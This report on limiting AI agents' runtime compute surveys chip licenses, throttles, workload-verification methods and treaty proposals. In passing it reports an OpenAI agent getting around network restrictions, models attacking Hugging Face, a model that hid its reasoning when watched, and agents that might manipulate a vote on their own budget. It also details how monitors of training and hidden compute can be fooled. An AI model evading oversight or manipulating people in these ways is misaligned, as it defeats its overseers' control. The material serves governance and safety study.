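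Cutting an agent's speed by 80% makes it five times slower. At 50 tokens a second, a task of 2 million tokens takes about 11 hours, and at 10 tokens a second it takes a little over two days. The extra time to investigate could be very useful to staff, but the agent can still finish. Like a compute ceiling, a throttle would have done little to stop the OpenAI agent that got around its network restrictions in September.

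### What each mechanism can limit

Only some of these controls could enforce a runtime compute limit.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Counts use | Caps use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term | No | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use | Roughly, through reports of chip activity | No |
| Offline license without a budget | Requires R&D | No | Only by stopping or slowing the chip when permission lapses |
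| Offline license with a budget | Requires R&D | Yes, per chip | Yes, total operations |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Yes, across chips | Yes, and can add other conditions |
| Throttle | Simulated only | No | Yes, speed but not the total |

The ratings for the location check, the licenses and FlexHEG come from Ansari. He published before Ma and Forzani, but their throttles would fall under "requires R&D" on his scale because the throttles have no working prototype.

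A chip could be designed to shut down whenever it failed to prove where it was, which Brass and Aarne call region locking. The location check would then be a way to disable chips as well as track them, and political trouble starts when a control can disable chips.

### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia opposes kill switches. It says its chips have no remote shutdown or built-in physical tracker, and it designed its Fleet Intelligence software only to read data. Chinese officials also object. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, including tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia and China both have commercial or strategic reasons to object, but the security argument still deserves an answer, because anyone who steals the keys to a government's kill switch could use it to stop every chip in a hospital or a power company's data center.

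The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and would have held the keys to. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone used it. The center also doubts that location checks would work reliably on a large scale.

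The Clipper comparison fits licenses and off-switches, which exist to give an outsider control of a chip, much better than it fits location checks. A location check reveals where a chip is but gives nobody control of it, though a flaw in the check might let a smuggler lie about the location or a spy map data centers. Huizenga's text partly reflects this distinction. It states that nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes to hardware for location checks, or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity. But this wording does not prohibit kill switches, and another clause preserves the department's powers under existing export law.

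Defenders of hardware controls can also argue that the controls don't have to be perfectly secure. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to save money will mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and license checks, which designers can largely address with signed software. Well-funded groups can also attack individual chips with commercially available tools. A state can take a chip apart in a laboratory, but it can't realistically do this to thousands of them, so it would do better to hide a flaw in the chips during design or manufacturing. Ansari would settle for chips that show evidence of tampering for inspectors to find later, much as nuclear inspectors try to detect cheating rather than make it impossible.

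This works well against physical attacks. It works less well against design mistakes, because a software attack that defeats the license check on one chip may defeat it on every chip of that model. It also depends on somebody inspecting the chips.

Better engineering would not settle who should have the power to renew or withhold a chip's license. Today that would probably be the United States, and countries that import chips have good reason to fear that it would use renewals as leverage in a trade dispute. An oppressive government could use the same power against its critics or a rival company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of their governments and cannot switch them off.

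Petrie and his co-authors suggest requiring approval from either all or a majority of a group of governments. Unanimity protects against abuse but lets any one member stop everybody's chips by refusing to renew their licenses. A majority rule avoids that problem but leaves the minority exposed to abuse. Ansari considers multi-party control of training runs speculative, and reports no detailed design that settles who would sign or what would happen if a signatory stopped responding. A throttle would limit the damage from a mistake, since a data center at one-fifth speed is still useful, although RAND's fallback to 1% would be much like a shutdown.

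### Lost sales and chips already installed

Chipmakers also worry that foreign customers will buy from a competitor whose chips have no such controls. Location checks alone seem unlikely to reduce sales much, given that Nvidia now imposes its own on customers abroad, but an off-switch might, particularly in countries that could buy from Huawei instead. Huizenga's text includes two concessions. Commerce may waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and export law can't deal with untracked foreign chips. The department must also consider whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries under looser export rules. A buyer in the Gulf might accept tracking if the alternative were a long wait for a license or no chips.

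Chips already in use are a harder problem. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If the companies began in January 2027, metering would be sufficiently widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari fears that chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries by then, leaving governments without a small group of companies to regulate.

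The industry's growth weakens this objection. If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI found, chips sold before a given date would account for about a sixth of total computing power two years later, and less than 3% after four years. Frontier developers replace their hardware quickly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so a control on new chips would soon cover most large operations.

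But older chips would still run agents well, and someone who wanted to avoid the controls would look for them. A regulator would have to rely on the counters already in these chips or on the provider's software. Ansari recommends adapting existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where providers cooperate, and reserving sealed guarantee processors for agreements between countries that do not trust each other.

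## Checking what a running data center computes

Sealed chips that meter their own work are years away. Until they exist, an outsider checking a limit on running agents, whom researchers call the verifier, has to rely on the electricity a data center draws, the traffic on its network and the records its operator keeps. The verifier may want to know which model ran, how much compute it used, and whether the chips were training or running inference. Work that the operator never mentioned is the hardest to detect.

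| Method | Which model ran | Compute used | Training or inference | Work the operator left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and utilization signals | No | Very roughly | Usually | Yes, if it looks different |
| Attestation by the chip | Yes | If the attested software counts it | If the attested software reports it | Only on chips that attest |
| Recomputing a sample of the log | Yes | For logged work | For logged work | No |
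| Watching network traffic | No | No | For large training runs | Sometimes |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes | For proved work | For proved work | No |

### Shavit's scheme for training runs

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early scheme that covered only training. A developer would keep a "training transcript", which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes as involving saved snapshots of the model's weights. Because training changes the weights step by step, an inspector who has two successive snapshots and the data used between them can repeat that stretch of training and check whether it turns the first snapshot into the second.

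Training produces a series of weight snapshots that a verifier can check, but inference leaves the weights unchanged. Its only record is the prompt and answer for each request, if somebody keeps them. Inference is easier to spot-check than training because a verifier can recompute one request without recomputing the others. But if the operator deletes a request, the rest of the log doesn't reveal the deletion, whereas if a stretch of training is missing, the remaining records don't explain how the weights changed from one snapshot to the next.

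### Telling training from inference by electricity

Unlike inference, training ends each step with an optimizer update, in which the chip changes the model's weights. The update mostly moves data to and from memory, so the chip's power draw briefly drops sharply.

Ansari reports that the kind of classifier *Governing Through the Cloud* describes identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs when nobody was trying to fool it. In 2026, several researchers tested how such classifiers perform when someone is trying to fool them.

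In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. Taking the readings did not measurably slow the chips. Over five rounds, they invented disguises for training and retrained the classifier to recognize them. The hardest disguises exploited knowledge of how the previous classifier worked. The retrained classifier caught between 43% and 87% of cases the first time it was tested on one of these.

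A false-alarm rate of 3% is too high for continuous monitoring. If it applied to every 30-second window, a chip that ran only inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to wait for a run of alarms before acting. The bigger problem is that the operator's software reads the counters and could report false figures. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if hardware protects the readings.

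A sensor that belongs to the verifier avoids this problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it was not trained on. Disguising the training slowed it by 28% to 69%, depending on the method and the model. The most effective disguise mixed small weight updates into a lot of inference, and a classifier not trained on that disguise detected it 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the dip in power during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%.

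*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that was built from recordings of the work the operator had declared (reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle) and that flags everything else. Unlike a classifier taught to recognize training, it needs no examples of cheating, and it suits an agreement under which operators must declare all their work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is still uncertain.

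The weak point is the original recording. If an inspector forgets to record some declared work, the monitor's alarm will usually sound constantly while that work runs, so somebody will notice. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and occasionally test the monitor by running training themselves. Kimpson adds that an alarm shows only that some work was undeclared, which might be an honest mistake. He compares it to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

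Both probe experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Fitting a probe to each of 100,000 chips would be a large job, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one meter for the whole building would be enough. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, and the building's power use rises and falls as this cycle repeats, about once a second. Their method tracks the cycle as its speed changes. In simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second.

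Of the eight disguises tested, only one hid much from the method. It varied the amount of work in each cycle by an extreme amount, which made learning so inefficient that small test models needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same quality. After a day of observation, the method still caught 87% of runs that used the strongest version of this disguise. Other machinery with a one-second cycle would also trigger the method. The data came from a model of a data center, not a real one, so the result is better evidence about what kind of meter to install than about how often the method would be right.

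### How much compute a power meter can miss

Enforcing a limit on running agents requires measuring how much they compute, and a power meter is much worse at that than at detecting training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how many operations a data center could hide without its total energy use revealing them. On an A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values being multiplied, while a hidden 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51. A data center could therefore do its declared work with less energy than expected and use the difference for undeclared computation.

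Hidden work is expressed as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. In the worst case, the operator declares work that uses 42% of the chip's capacity, and the meter cannot rule out hidden work in all the remaining time. The fraction is then 1.16, which is above 1 because 8-bit work runs twice as fast as work in the declared format. A verifier would learn no more from the meter than from counting the chips. The 1.16 figure is an upper bound, but a schedule that the researchers constructed hid at least 0.41. If the verifier can also rerun the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the bound falls to 0.059.

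Even 0.059 is enough compute for many agents. A thousand A100s have a combined peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and 5.9% of that is 1.8 × 10¹⁶. That is enough to run about 3,700 agents at 50 tokens a second each, using the 50-billion-weight model from earlier examples, or perhaps a tenth as many once the chips have to wait for memory. At 1.16, the same calculation gives 72,000 agents before the memory slowdown. Power readings alone would not be enough to enforce a ceiling on agents, but they could help if enforcement relied mainly on other evidence.

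### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

All these classifiers assume that training and inference are separate activities, but reinforcement learning combines them, because the model runs inference to write the attempts it then trains on. If the developer trains on every attempt, a quarter of the operations are inference, by the formulas given earlier.

Writing tokens takes a larger share of chip time than of computation, because chips write tokens inefficiently. If they reach 10% of their peak speed when writing and 40% when training, writing takes 57% of the time. That rises to 84% if the developer trains only on the best quarter of the attempts. A monitor that samples such a cluster at random moments would correctly find that it spends most of its time on inference.

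A developer can also generate the attempts on one group of chips and update the weights on another. A classifier would correctly label the first group's work as inference, even though all of its output is for training, because electrical signals don't show what the output is for. How often the weights change might be a better sign. A model that serves customers may keep the same weights for weeks, whereas chips generating attempts for reinforcement learning receive new weights frequently. Attestation or network monitoring could reveal these updates.

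There is some reason for optimism about detecting training that shares a chip with inference. Several of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises mixed each training step with 2 to 20 times as much inference, which looks a lot like reinforcement learning. In the round that introduced these disguises, the retrained classifier caught 87–100% of disguises it had not seen. But the ordinary training in the study's data was supervised learning, fine-tuning and training spread over several chips, so the same figures may not hold for a frontier developer's reinforcement learning runs.

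### Attestation of the software and the model

Some AI chips support confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip keeps code and data hidden even from whoever runs the server. This part can also attest to what it is running. As in a location check, the chip signs a random number from the verifier, along with a short fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded. The verifier compares the fingerprint with that of the approved model. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint.

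This is the most direct evidence of which model a chip has loaded. It doesn't show how much the model is used unless the approved software also counts tokens and signs the total, which would let an outsider trust the counts a provider uses for billing. O'Gara and colleagues expect that customers could use confidential computing to prove specific facts about their work without revealing their code or data.

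Signing an attestation takes almost no computing. Attestation doesn't have a false-alarm rate as a classifier does, but it can fail completely. Someone who extracts the key or finds a flaw in the approved software can make a false statement that looks valid. Attestation also covers only the chips that the operator attests, so the verifier still needs a reliable count of the chips. An operator with 1,000 chips could attest 900 of them and use the other 100 for something else.

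Attestation could also make it possible to trust the sensor readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. They say this would require a protected path from the sensors, signed readings that nobody can replay later, and proof that the monitoring program is genuine. According to Kimpson and colleagues, monitoring firmware with these protections does not yet exist.

### Recomputing a sample

A verifier can also check the operator's log by doing some of the work again. This would expose an operator that reported work by a small model while running a large one. The procedure would go roughly like this:

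1. The operator logs the prompt, answer, settings and random seed for every request, and sends the verifier a fingerprint of the log so that it cannot change the entries later.
2. The verifier picks entries at random.
3. A trusted machine runs each prompt and answer through the declared model.
4. The verifier compares each token in the answer with the one the model would have chosen.

Models choose their tokens partly by chance, so their output depends on the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Even without randomness, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times without randomness, produced 80 different answers.

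The proposed solution is to compare the outputs token by token and measure how far each mismatch is from what the reference model would have produced. The trusted machine reads the operator's actual answer, so one mismatch does not throw off the comparison of later tokens. When both machines used the same random seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly compressed its model to 4-bit numbers. Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, the method worked less well when the provider and verifier used different kinds of chips, and it missed some very small changes in how the provider sampled tokens.

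The operator does no extra computing beyond keeping the log. A chip can process a finished text about three to five times faster than it can generate one, so a verifier could recheck 1% of all tokens with between 0.2% and 0.33% as much hardware as it takes to generate all of them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes running the checks on a separate server with isolated hardware, so that they do not slow the system that serves customers.

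Karvonen and colleagues also tried comparing compressed records of the model's internal calculations. This method can detect 4-bit compression from only two tokens, but the operator has to save the records as the model runs. It also proves less, because an operator could write any text, run the declared model over it afterwards and produce a valid record even though the model didn't write the text.

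The number of entries to recheck depends on the share that the operator misreports. If a share f of jobs is false and the verifier recomputes n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 1% of jobs misreported, 300 checks give:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The total number of jobs hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a hundred million jobs as for a million. If only 0.1% of the jobs are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

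The formula holds only if recomputing a false entry always exposes it. If recomputing exposes it only 80% of the time, the chance of catching a false entry in the first example falls to 91%. A test that wrongly flags 1% of entries would also produce about three false accusations against an honest operator in 300 checks, so the verifier should recheck flagged entries with more tokens before accusing anyone.

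Agents also make sampling harder because their jobs vary so much in size. One agent task might use more compute than 10,000 short chats, but a verifier who draws jobs at random would almost never select it. Drawing tokens at random and rechecking the passages around them would work better, because a task with 1% of the tokens would have a 1% chance of selection in each draw. The verifier would also need to weight tokens from different models by the compute they take. The verifier does not need to repeat the agent's web searches or rerun its programs, because the log contains the results the model read.

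These checks don't reveal a job that the operator left out of the log. To find one, the verifier has to compare the logged work with the number of chips, their electricity use and their network traffic. Rerunning logged work helps with this comparison too, because it reduces what the power meter can miss.

### Watching and restricting traffic between chips

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that measurements from network switches could help identify frontier training, since thousands of chips working on one model exchange data in distinctive patterns. Rahman and Tajdari found that training spread over up to eight chips was harder to hide than training on one. Their classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised multi-chip runs. They attribute this to the traffic between chips, but none of their nine readings measures Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip links directly, so the classifier could have detected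 that traffic only through its side effects.

A verifier could also restrict traffic without interpreting it. Suppose an agreement divides a data center into groups of chips, each just large enough to run one copy of the 50-billion-weight model, and caps the links between groups at 1 gigabyte a second. In ordinary training, the copies exchange a 16-bit correction for every weight, or 100 gigabytes, in each cycle. At the capped speed, this would take 100 seconds instead of about one. The cap would barely affect agents, since ten thousand of them writing 50 tokens a second each produce only about 2 megabytes of text a second.

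Such a cap can keep a site that is licensed for inference from becoming a training site, without anyone reading the traffic. It does not limit agents. It may not stop reinforcement learning either, because sending a full set of new 8-bit weights would take 50 seconds, a delay that a developer updating its model once an hour could tolerate. The verifier would also have to inspect the cables, since data could bypass the cap through an undeclared link.

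### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Recomputation requires the verifier's machine to have the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The operator runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that this particular model turned a given prompt into a given answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Such proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a 2-million-token agent task would take 168 years of computing. Another system needed 16 minutes of preparation, then about 13 minutes for each pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. These figures date from November 2025 at the latest, and the methods may have improved since, but they would have to be enormously faster to cover the ordinary work of a data center.

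A proof also shows only that a stated calculation is correct. Kimpson and colleagues cite 2026 research showing that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs with little computation, so a valid proof does not guarantee that the operator did the large computation it claimed. Like recomputation, a proof does not cover jobs the operator never discloses.

### Keeping weights and conversations secret

The measurements a verifier needs could also expose the operator's model and its users' private data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and even parts of users' text, so power readings could be risky even though they contain no text. An agreement could reduce this risk by specifying the slowest meter that works. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, and the building meter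 needs only two readings a second.

Recomputation exposes much more, because the trusted machine needs both the weights and real conversations. The machine could stay inside the operator's building, with no outside connection except one that carries a pass or fail for each entry. Before anyone sealed it, the operator would have to check that it leaks nothing, and the verifier would have to check that it cannot pass a false entry. Sampling also limits exposure, since 300 checks in a million cover only 0.03% of the jobs.

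Some providers have promised certain customers not to keep logs of their prompts and answers, which leaves a verifier nothing to recompute. The operator could instead send a random share of requests to the sealed machine as they arrive and delete them after the check. The verifier would have to make sure that the operator did not choose which requests to send, for example by having the sealed machine select them. That machine would need to have access to every request, if only briefly.

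## Proposals for ceilings on running compute

Ansari found no American, European or British rule that sets requirements for inference compute, so the proposed limits come from researchers and campaigners. Several of their best-known plans restrict training or research but put few limits on running systems.

### Aguirre's speed limit

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, makes the most direct proposal. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he asks governments to impose two hard caps:

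- 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute that goes into any output of an AI model
- 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the rate at which a system computes its outputs

The second cap limits runtime compute to the peak 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s. Executive Order 14110 used the same figure as its threshold for reporting computing clusters, but did not prohibit exceeding it. A system running at the cap would take just under four months to perform 10²⁷ operations.

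The essay's *Appendixes* define what counts toward an output. The total includes every calculation that could have changed the output: running the model, training it, preparing its data, and producing any earlier AI output used in these steps. The count goes back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. A distilled model's total therefore includes the training compute of the larger model it imitates, which the European rules leave out. The total also includes long reasoning, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have 10²⁶ FLOP left for any one answer, and at the maximum speed it would use that up in about 12 days.

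The rate is harder to measure. Aguirre approximates it as the total speed of the cluster running the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of them served customers, their peak speed would be about 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, nearly nine times the cap. But most customers' conversations do not affect each other, so under the fuller definition they would count as separate outputs, each far below the cap. Agents that exchange messages would count together, so a company could not avoid the cap by dividing a project among many copies. Someone would have to trace which agents had influenced which, and that could be very difficult when agents read one another's work on the open web.

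The cap must also specify how many bits are used for each number in the operations it counts. Aguirre would require reports starting at 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and he equates the second figure with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 16 bits, reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take about 450 B200s, so his figure of 100 is right only if the B200s use far fewer bits per number.

Enforcement would begin in the United States, where the government would ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, linked clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor". The governor would receive data on their use and could withhold the signed licenses that chips need to keep working. The United States, China and other chipmaking countries would then create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency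 would receive usage reports directly from the hardware, and could lower the caps as software improved or raise them if researchers could guarantee safety.

Aguirre mainly wants the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thinks a compute limit is unlikely to stop less extreme but still dangerous systems unless the limit is quite low. He proposes licensing and strict liability for those systems. Under strict liability, developers pay for harm even without proof that they were careless.

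### Two plans built on prohibition

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, is more centralized than Aguirre's proposal. Aguirre describes it as sending all frontier development through a single international body, with outright prohibitions where he would use graduated restrictions. He endorses the plan but expects it to need more political will than his own. Under *A Narrow Path*, national regulators would limit AI systems' ability to improve themselves, and developers would have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe, before deploying it. This requirement controls whether a system may start running but does not by itself limit how much compute it uses afterwards.

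Proposals for a compute treaty predate both plans. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a much fuller draft from MIRI's technical governance team, would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model.

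The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or chips with equivalent computing power, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the prohibition threshold.

A new Coalition Technical Body would inspect the facilities. It could restrict the links between chips, and a facility whose chips it could not verify would have to close. An Executive Council would oversee this body. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and its decisions would have to be unanimous. Violators could face sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would allow targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

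The draft puts no ceiling on running compute. Inspectors would first determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, and the owner could keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. They say governments would also have to control inference if such a model already existed, or one that could automate much of AI research. This "would require more invasive measures", which they do not specify.

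That exception matters more now than when the team wrote it, because OpenAI's models have since attacked Hugging Face and leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research. Neither development proves that an existing model could cause a catastrophe, but under the team's reasoning, both strengthen the case for governments to prepare controls on inference.

### What "pacing" would limit

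The belief that automated research is close comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement does not mention compute or specify a unit, number or enforcer for a limit. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

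*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. The signatories disagreed about what it meant. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam, who did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

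Later replies are more specific. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His limit applies to progress, which is not measured in FLOP. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that governments define when automated research becomes severely risky. Past that point, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats restrictions on companies' inputs and methods, such as limits on compute or on using AI to automate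 research, as the most representative kind of pacing proposal.

A compute limit on automated research would have to specify which compute it covers. Research agents use inference to read, plan and write code, and the experiments they design use additional compute. A limit on the agents' inference would not restrict the experiments, and a developer could respond by giving fewer agents better instructions. A limit on experiments would also slow human researchers. Either limit would require the company to label the work, and the labels would be hard to check because an agent repairing a data-handling program might be doing AI research or ordinary maintenance. A cap on all of a company's internal compute would not require labels, but it would restrict all internal work, including safety research.

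How much time a compute limit would gain is also uncertain. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, halving it sets a developer back only about six months. Such a short delay eases the concern that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, but it also means that halving compute would not gain the several years that some might want from a limit.

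ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that the United States could restrict its own developers and probably keep a reduced lead. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about the United States acting alone. They expect that if it halted without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

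### A budget set by the people affected

In the plans above, governments or companies would set the limits. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) instead proposes letting the people an agent affects decide how much compute it gets. The paper presents a mathematical model and reports no trial.

The model divides time into periods. In each one, verified individuals contribute a special currency either to authorize the agent or to halt it. The agent has no currency of its own and cannot contribute. At the deadline, a formula sets the agent's budget:

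β = D × min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻, μ))

- β (beta) is the compute the agent may use in the coming period, measured in FLOP, tokens, running time or calls to tools.
- D is 1 if the agent has authorization to run and 0 if it does not.
- Γ (gamma) is a safety ceiling based on outside evaluations, which no contribution can raise.
- S⁺ and S⁻ are the support for running the agent and for halting it.
- ρ (rho) is the rule that converts net support, S⁺ − S⁻, into compute. More net support gives more compute.
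- μ (mu) is a subsidy that a public body or other patron can provide, so that the same net support buys more compute.

The "min" means that the agent gets whichever is smaller, the ceiling or the amount its support has earned.

Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. The method comes from quadratic funding, a scheme for dividing money among public projects, and it favors a large number of contributors over a large sum. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 each and one objector gives 36:

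S⁺ = (√4 + √4 + √4 + √4 + √4)² = 10² = 100

S⁻ = (√36)² = 36

The objector gave more than all the supporters together, 36 against 20, but the supporters win with net support of 64.

The agent still has to meet three conditions before D becomes 1. Outside evaluators must have certified it as safe to run, S⁺ must reach a quorum, and net support must reach a starting margin. An agent that is already running needs a lower margin to continue, so small changes in opinion do not keep switching it on and off.

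As an example with invented numbers, suppose the quorum is 60, the starting margin is 50 and the continuing margin is 20. Each unit of net support allows a million tokens, up to a safety ceiling of 50 million. Net support of 64 would allow 64 million tokens, but the ceiling limits the agent to 50 million. In the next period, one supporter drops out, so S⁺ falls to (4 × √4)² = 64 and net support falls to 28. That is too little to start an agent but enough to keep one running, now on 28 million tokens.

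If the agent runs, the contributions pay for its compute and oversight. If it does not, contributors get refunds, plus a bonus for having committed early. The company deploying the agent posts a bond, which goes to objectors if a later review finds that the agent harmed them. In return, the bond caps the company's liability as long as the agent stays within its authorized limits. A signed license would carry the budget to the chip. Chandra and colleagues say that existing hardware mechanisms are prototypes of this kind of enforcement, but Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering.

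Two proofs show that, under certain assumptions, people do best by contributing to the side they really favor, and that the agent runs exactly when broad support passes the required margins. The second assumes that everyone knows how much everyone else values or fears the agent, which would rarely be true in a real town or company.

The formula also depends heavily on identity checks. If the objector in the example could pass as five people giving 7.2 each, the opposition would count as 180 and stop the agent. The model assumes some other system prevents this.

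Even with honest voters, the outcome in this example could do more harm than good. The objector may have given 36 because the agent would hurt her badly, in which case five people with little to gain have outvoted someone who stands to lose more than they gain together. The bond might compensate her afterwards, if the reviewers agree that she suffered harm. Chandra and colleagues present the example as many voices outweighing one person's wealth, but they concede that willingness to contribute is not the same as welfare and that their formula only partly corrects for wealth.

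The proposal excludes catastrophic and irreversible harms, because a vote is the wrong way to decide about them and the safety ceiling has to take priority. The scheme suits agents that have a definite community, reversible effects and results that someone can check, such as those that allocate a city's electricity or time on a shared scientific computer. It is a poor fit for general chatbots, personal assistants and weapons.

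Chandra and colleagues call manipulation the central open problem. A capable agent could persuade the people who vote on its budget, fake popular support, or behave well until it had won more compute. Basing compensation on verified outcomes rather than opinion makes manipulation less rewarding, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

The scheme's protection against a dangerous agent therefore depends almost entirely on the safety ceiling, Γ. The paper takes Γ as given and proposes a way to share out compute below it, so someone else still has to choose its value.

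| Proposal | What it limits | Number | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Compute rate of a running system | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | National governments, then an international agency |
| Aguirre | Total compute behind any output, including training | 10²⁷ FLOP | The same |
| Scher and colleagues | Training | 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition Technical Body, under a US–China council |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips outside monitored facilities | 16 H100s or equivalent | The same |
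| *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated AI development, by means not yet chosen | None | None named |
| Chandra and colleagues | Compute of one agent per period | Set by vote, up to Γ | Whoever holds the key that signs licenses |

### The case for slowing a running system

An agent that goes wrong can do only so much before somebody stops it. A ceiling limits that amount:

work done before anyone intervenes ≤ permitted rate × response time

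OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to end the September run. In that time, a thousand agents writing 50 tokens a second would produce 450 million tokens. A ceiling that held the fleet to ten agents would have limited the output to 4.5 million tokens, which investigators could also read much sooner.

A ceiling works even if no one understands what the agent intends, because an agent that hides its plans still needs compute to carry them out. This is an advantage because the usual tests are becoming less dependable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading.

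Aguirre's small, renewable allowances add a further protection because the system stops when nobody renews its license. The authority does not have to get a shutdown command through to a machine that might resist it. A smaller fleet would also do less automated research, which could give people more time to study each new model before the next one arrives.

### Harm that needs little compute

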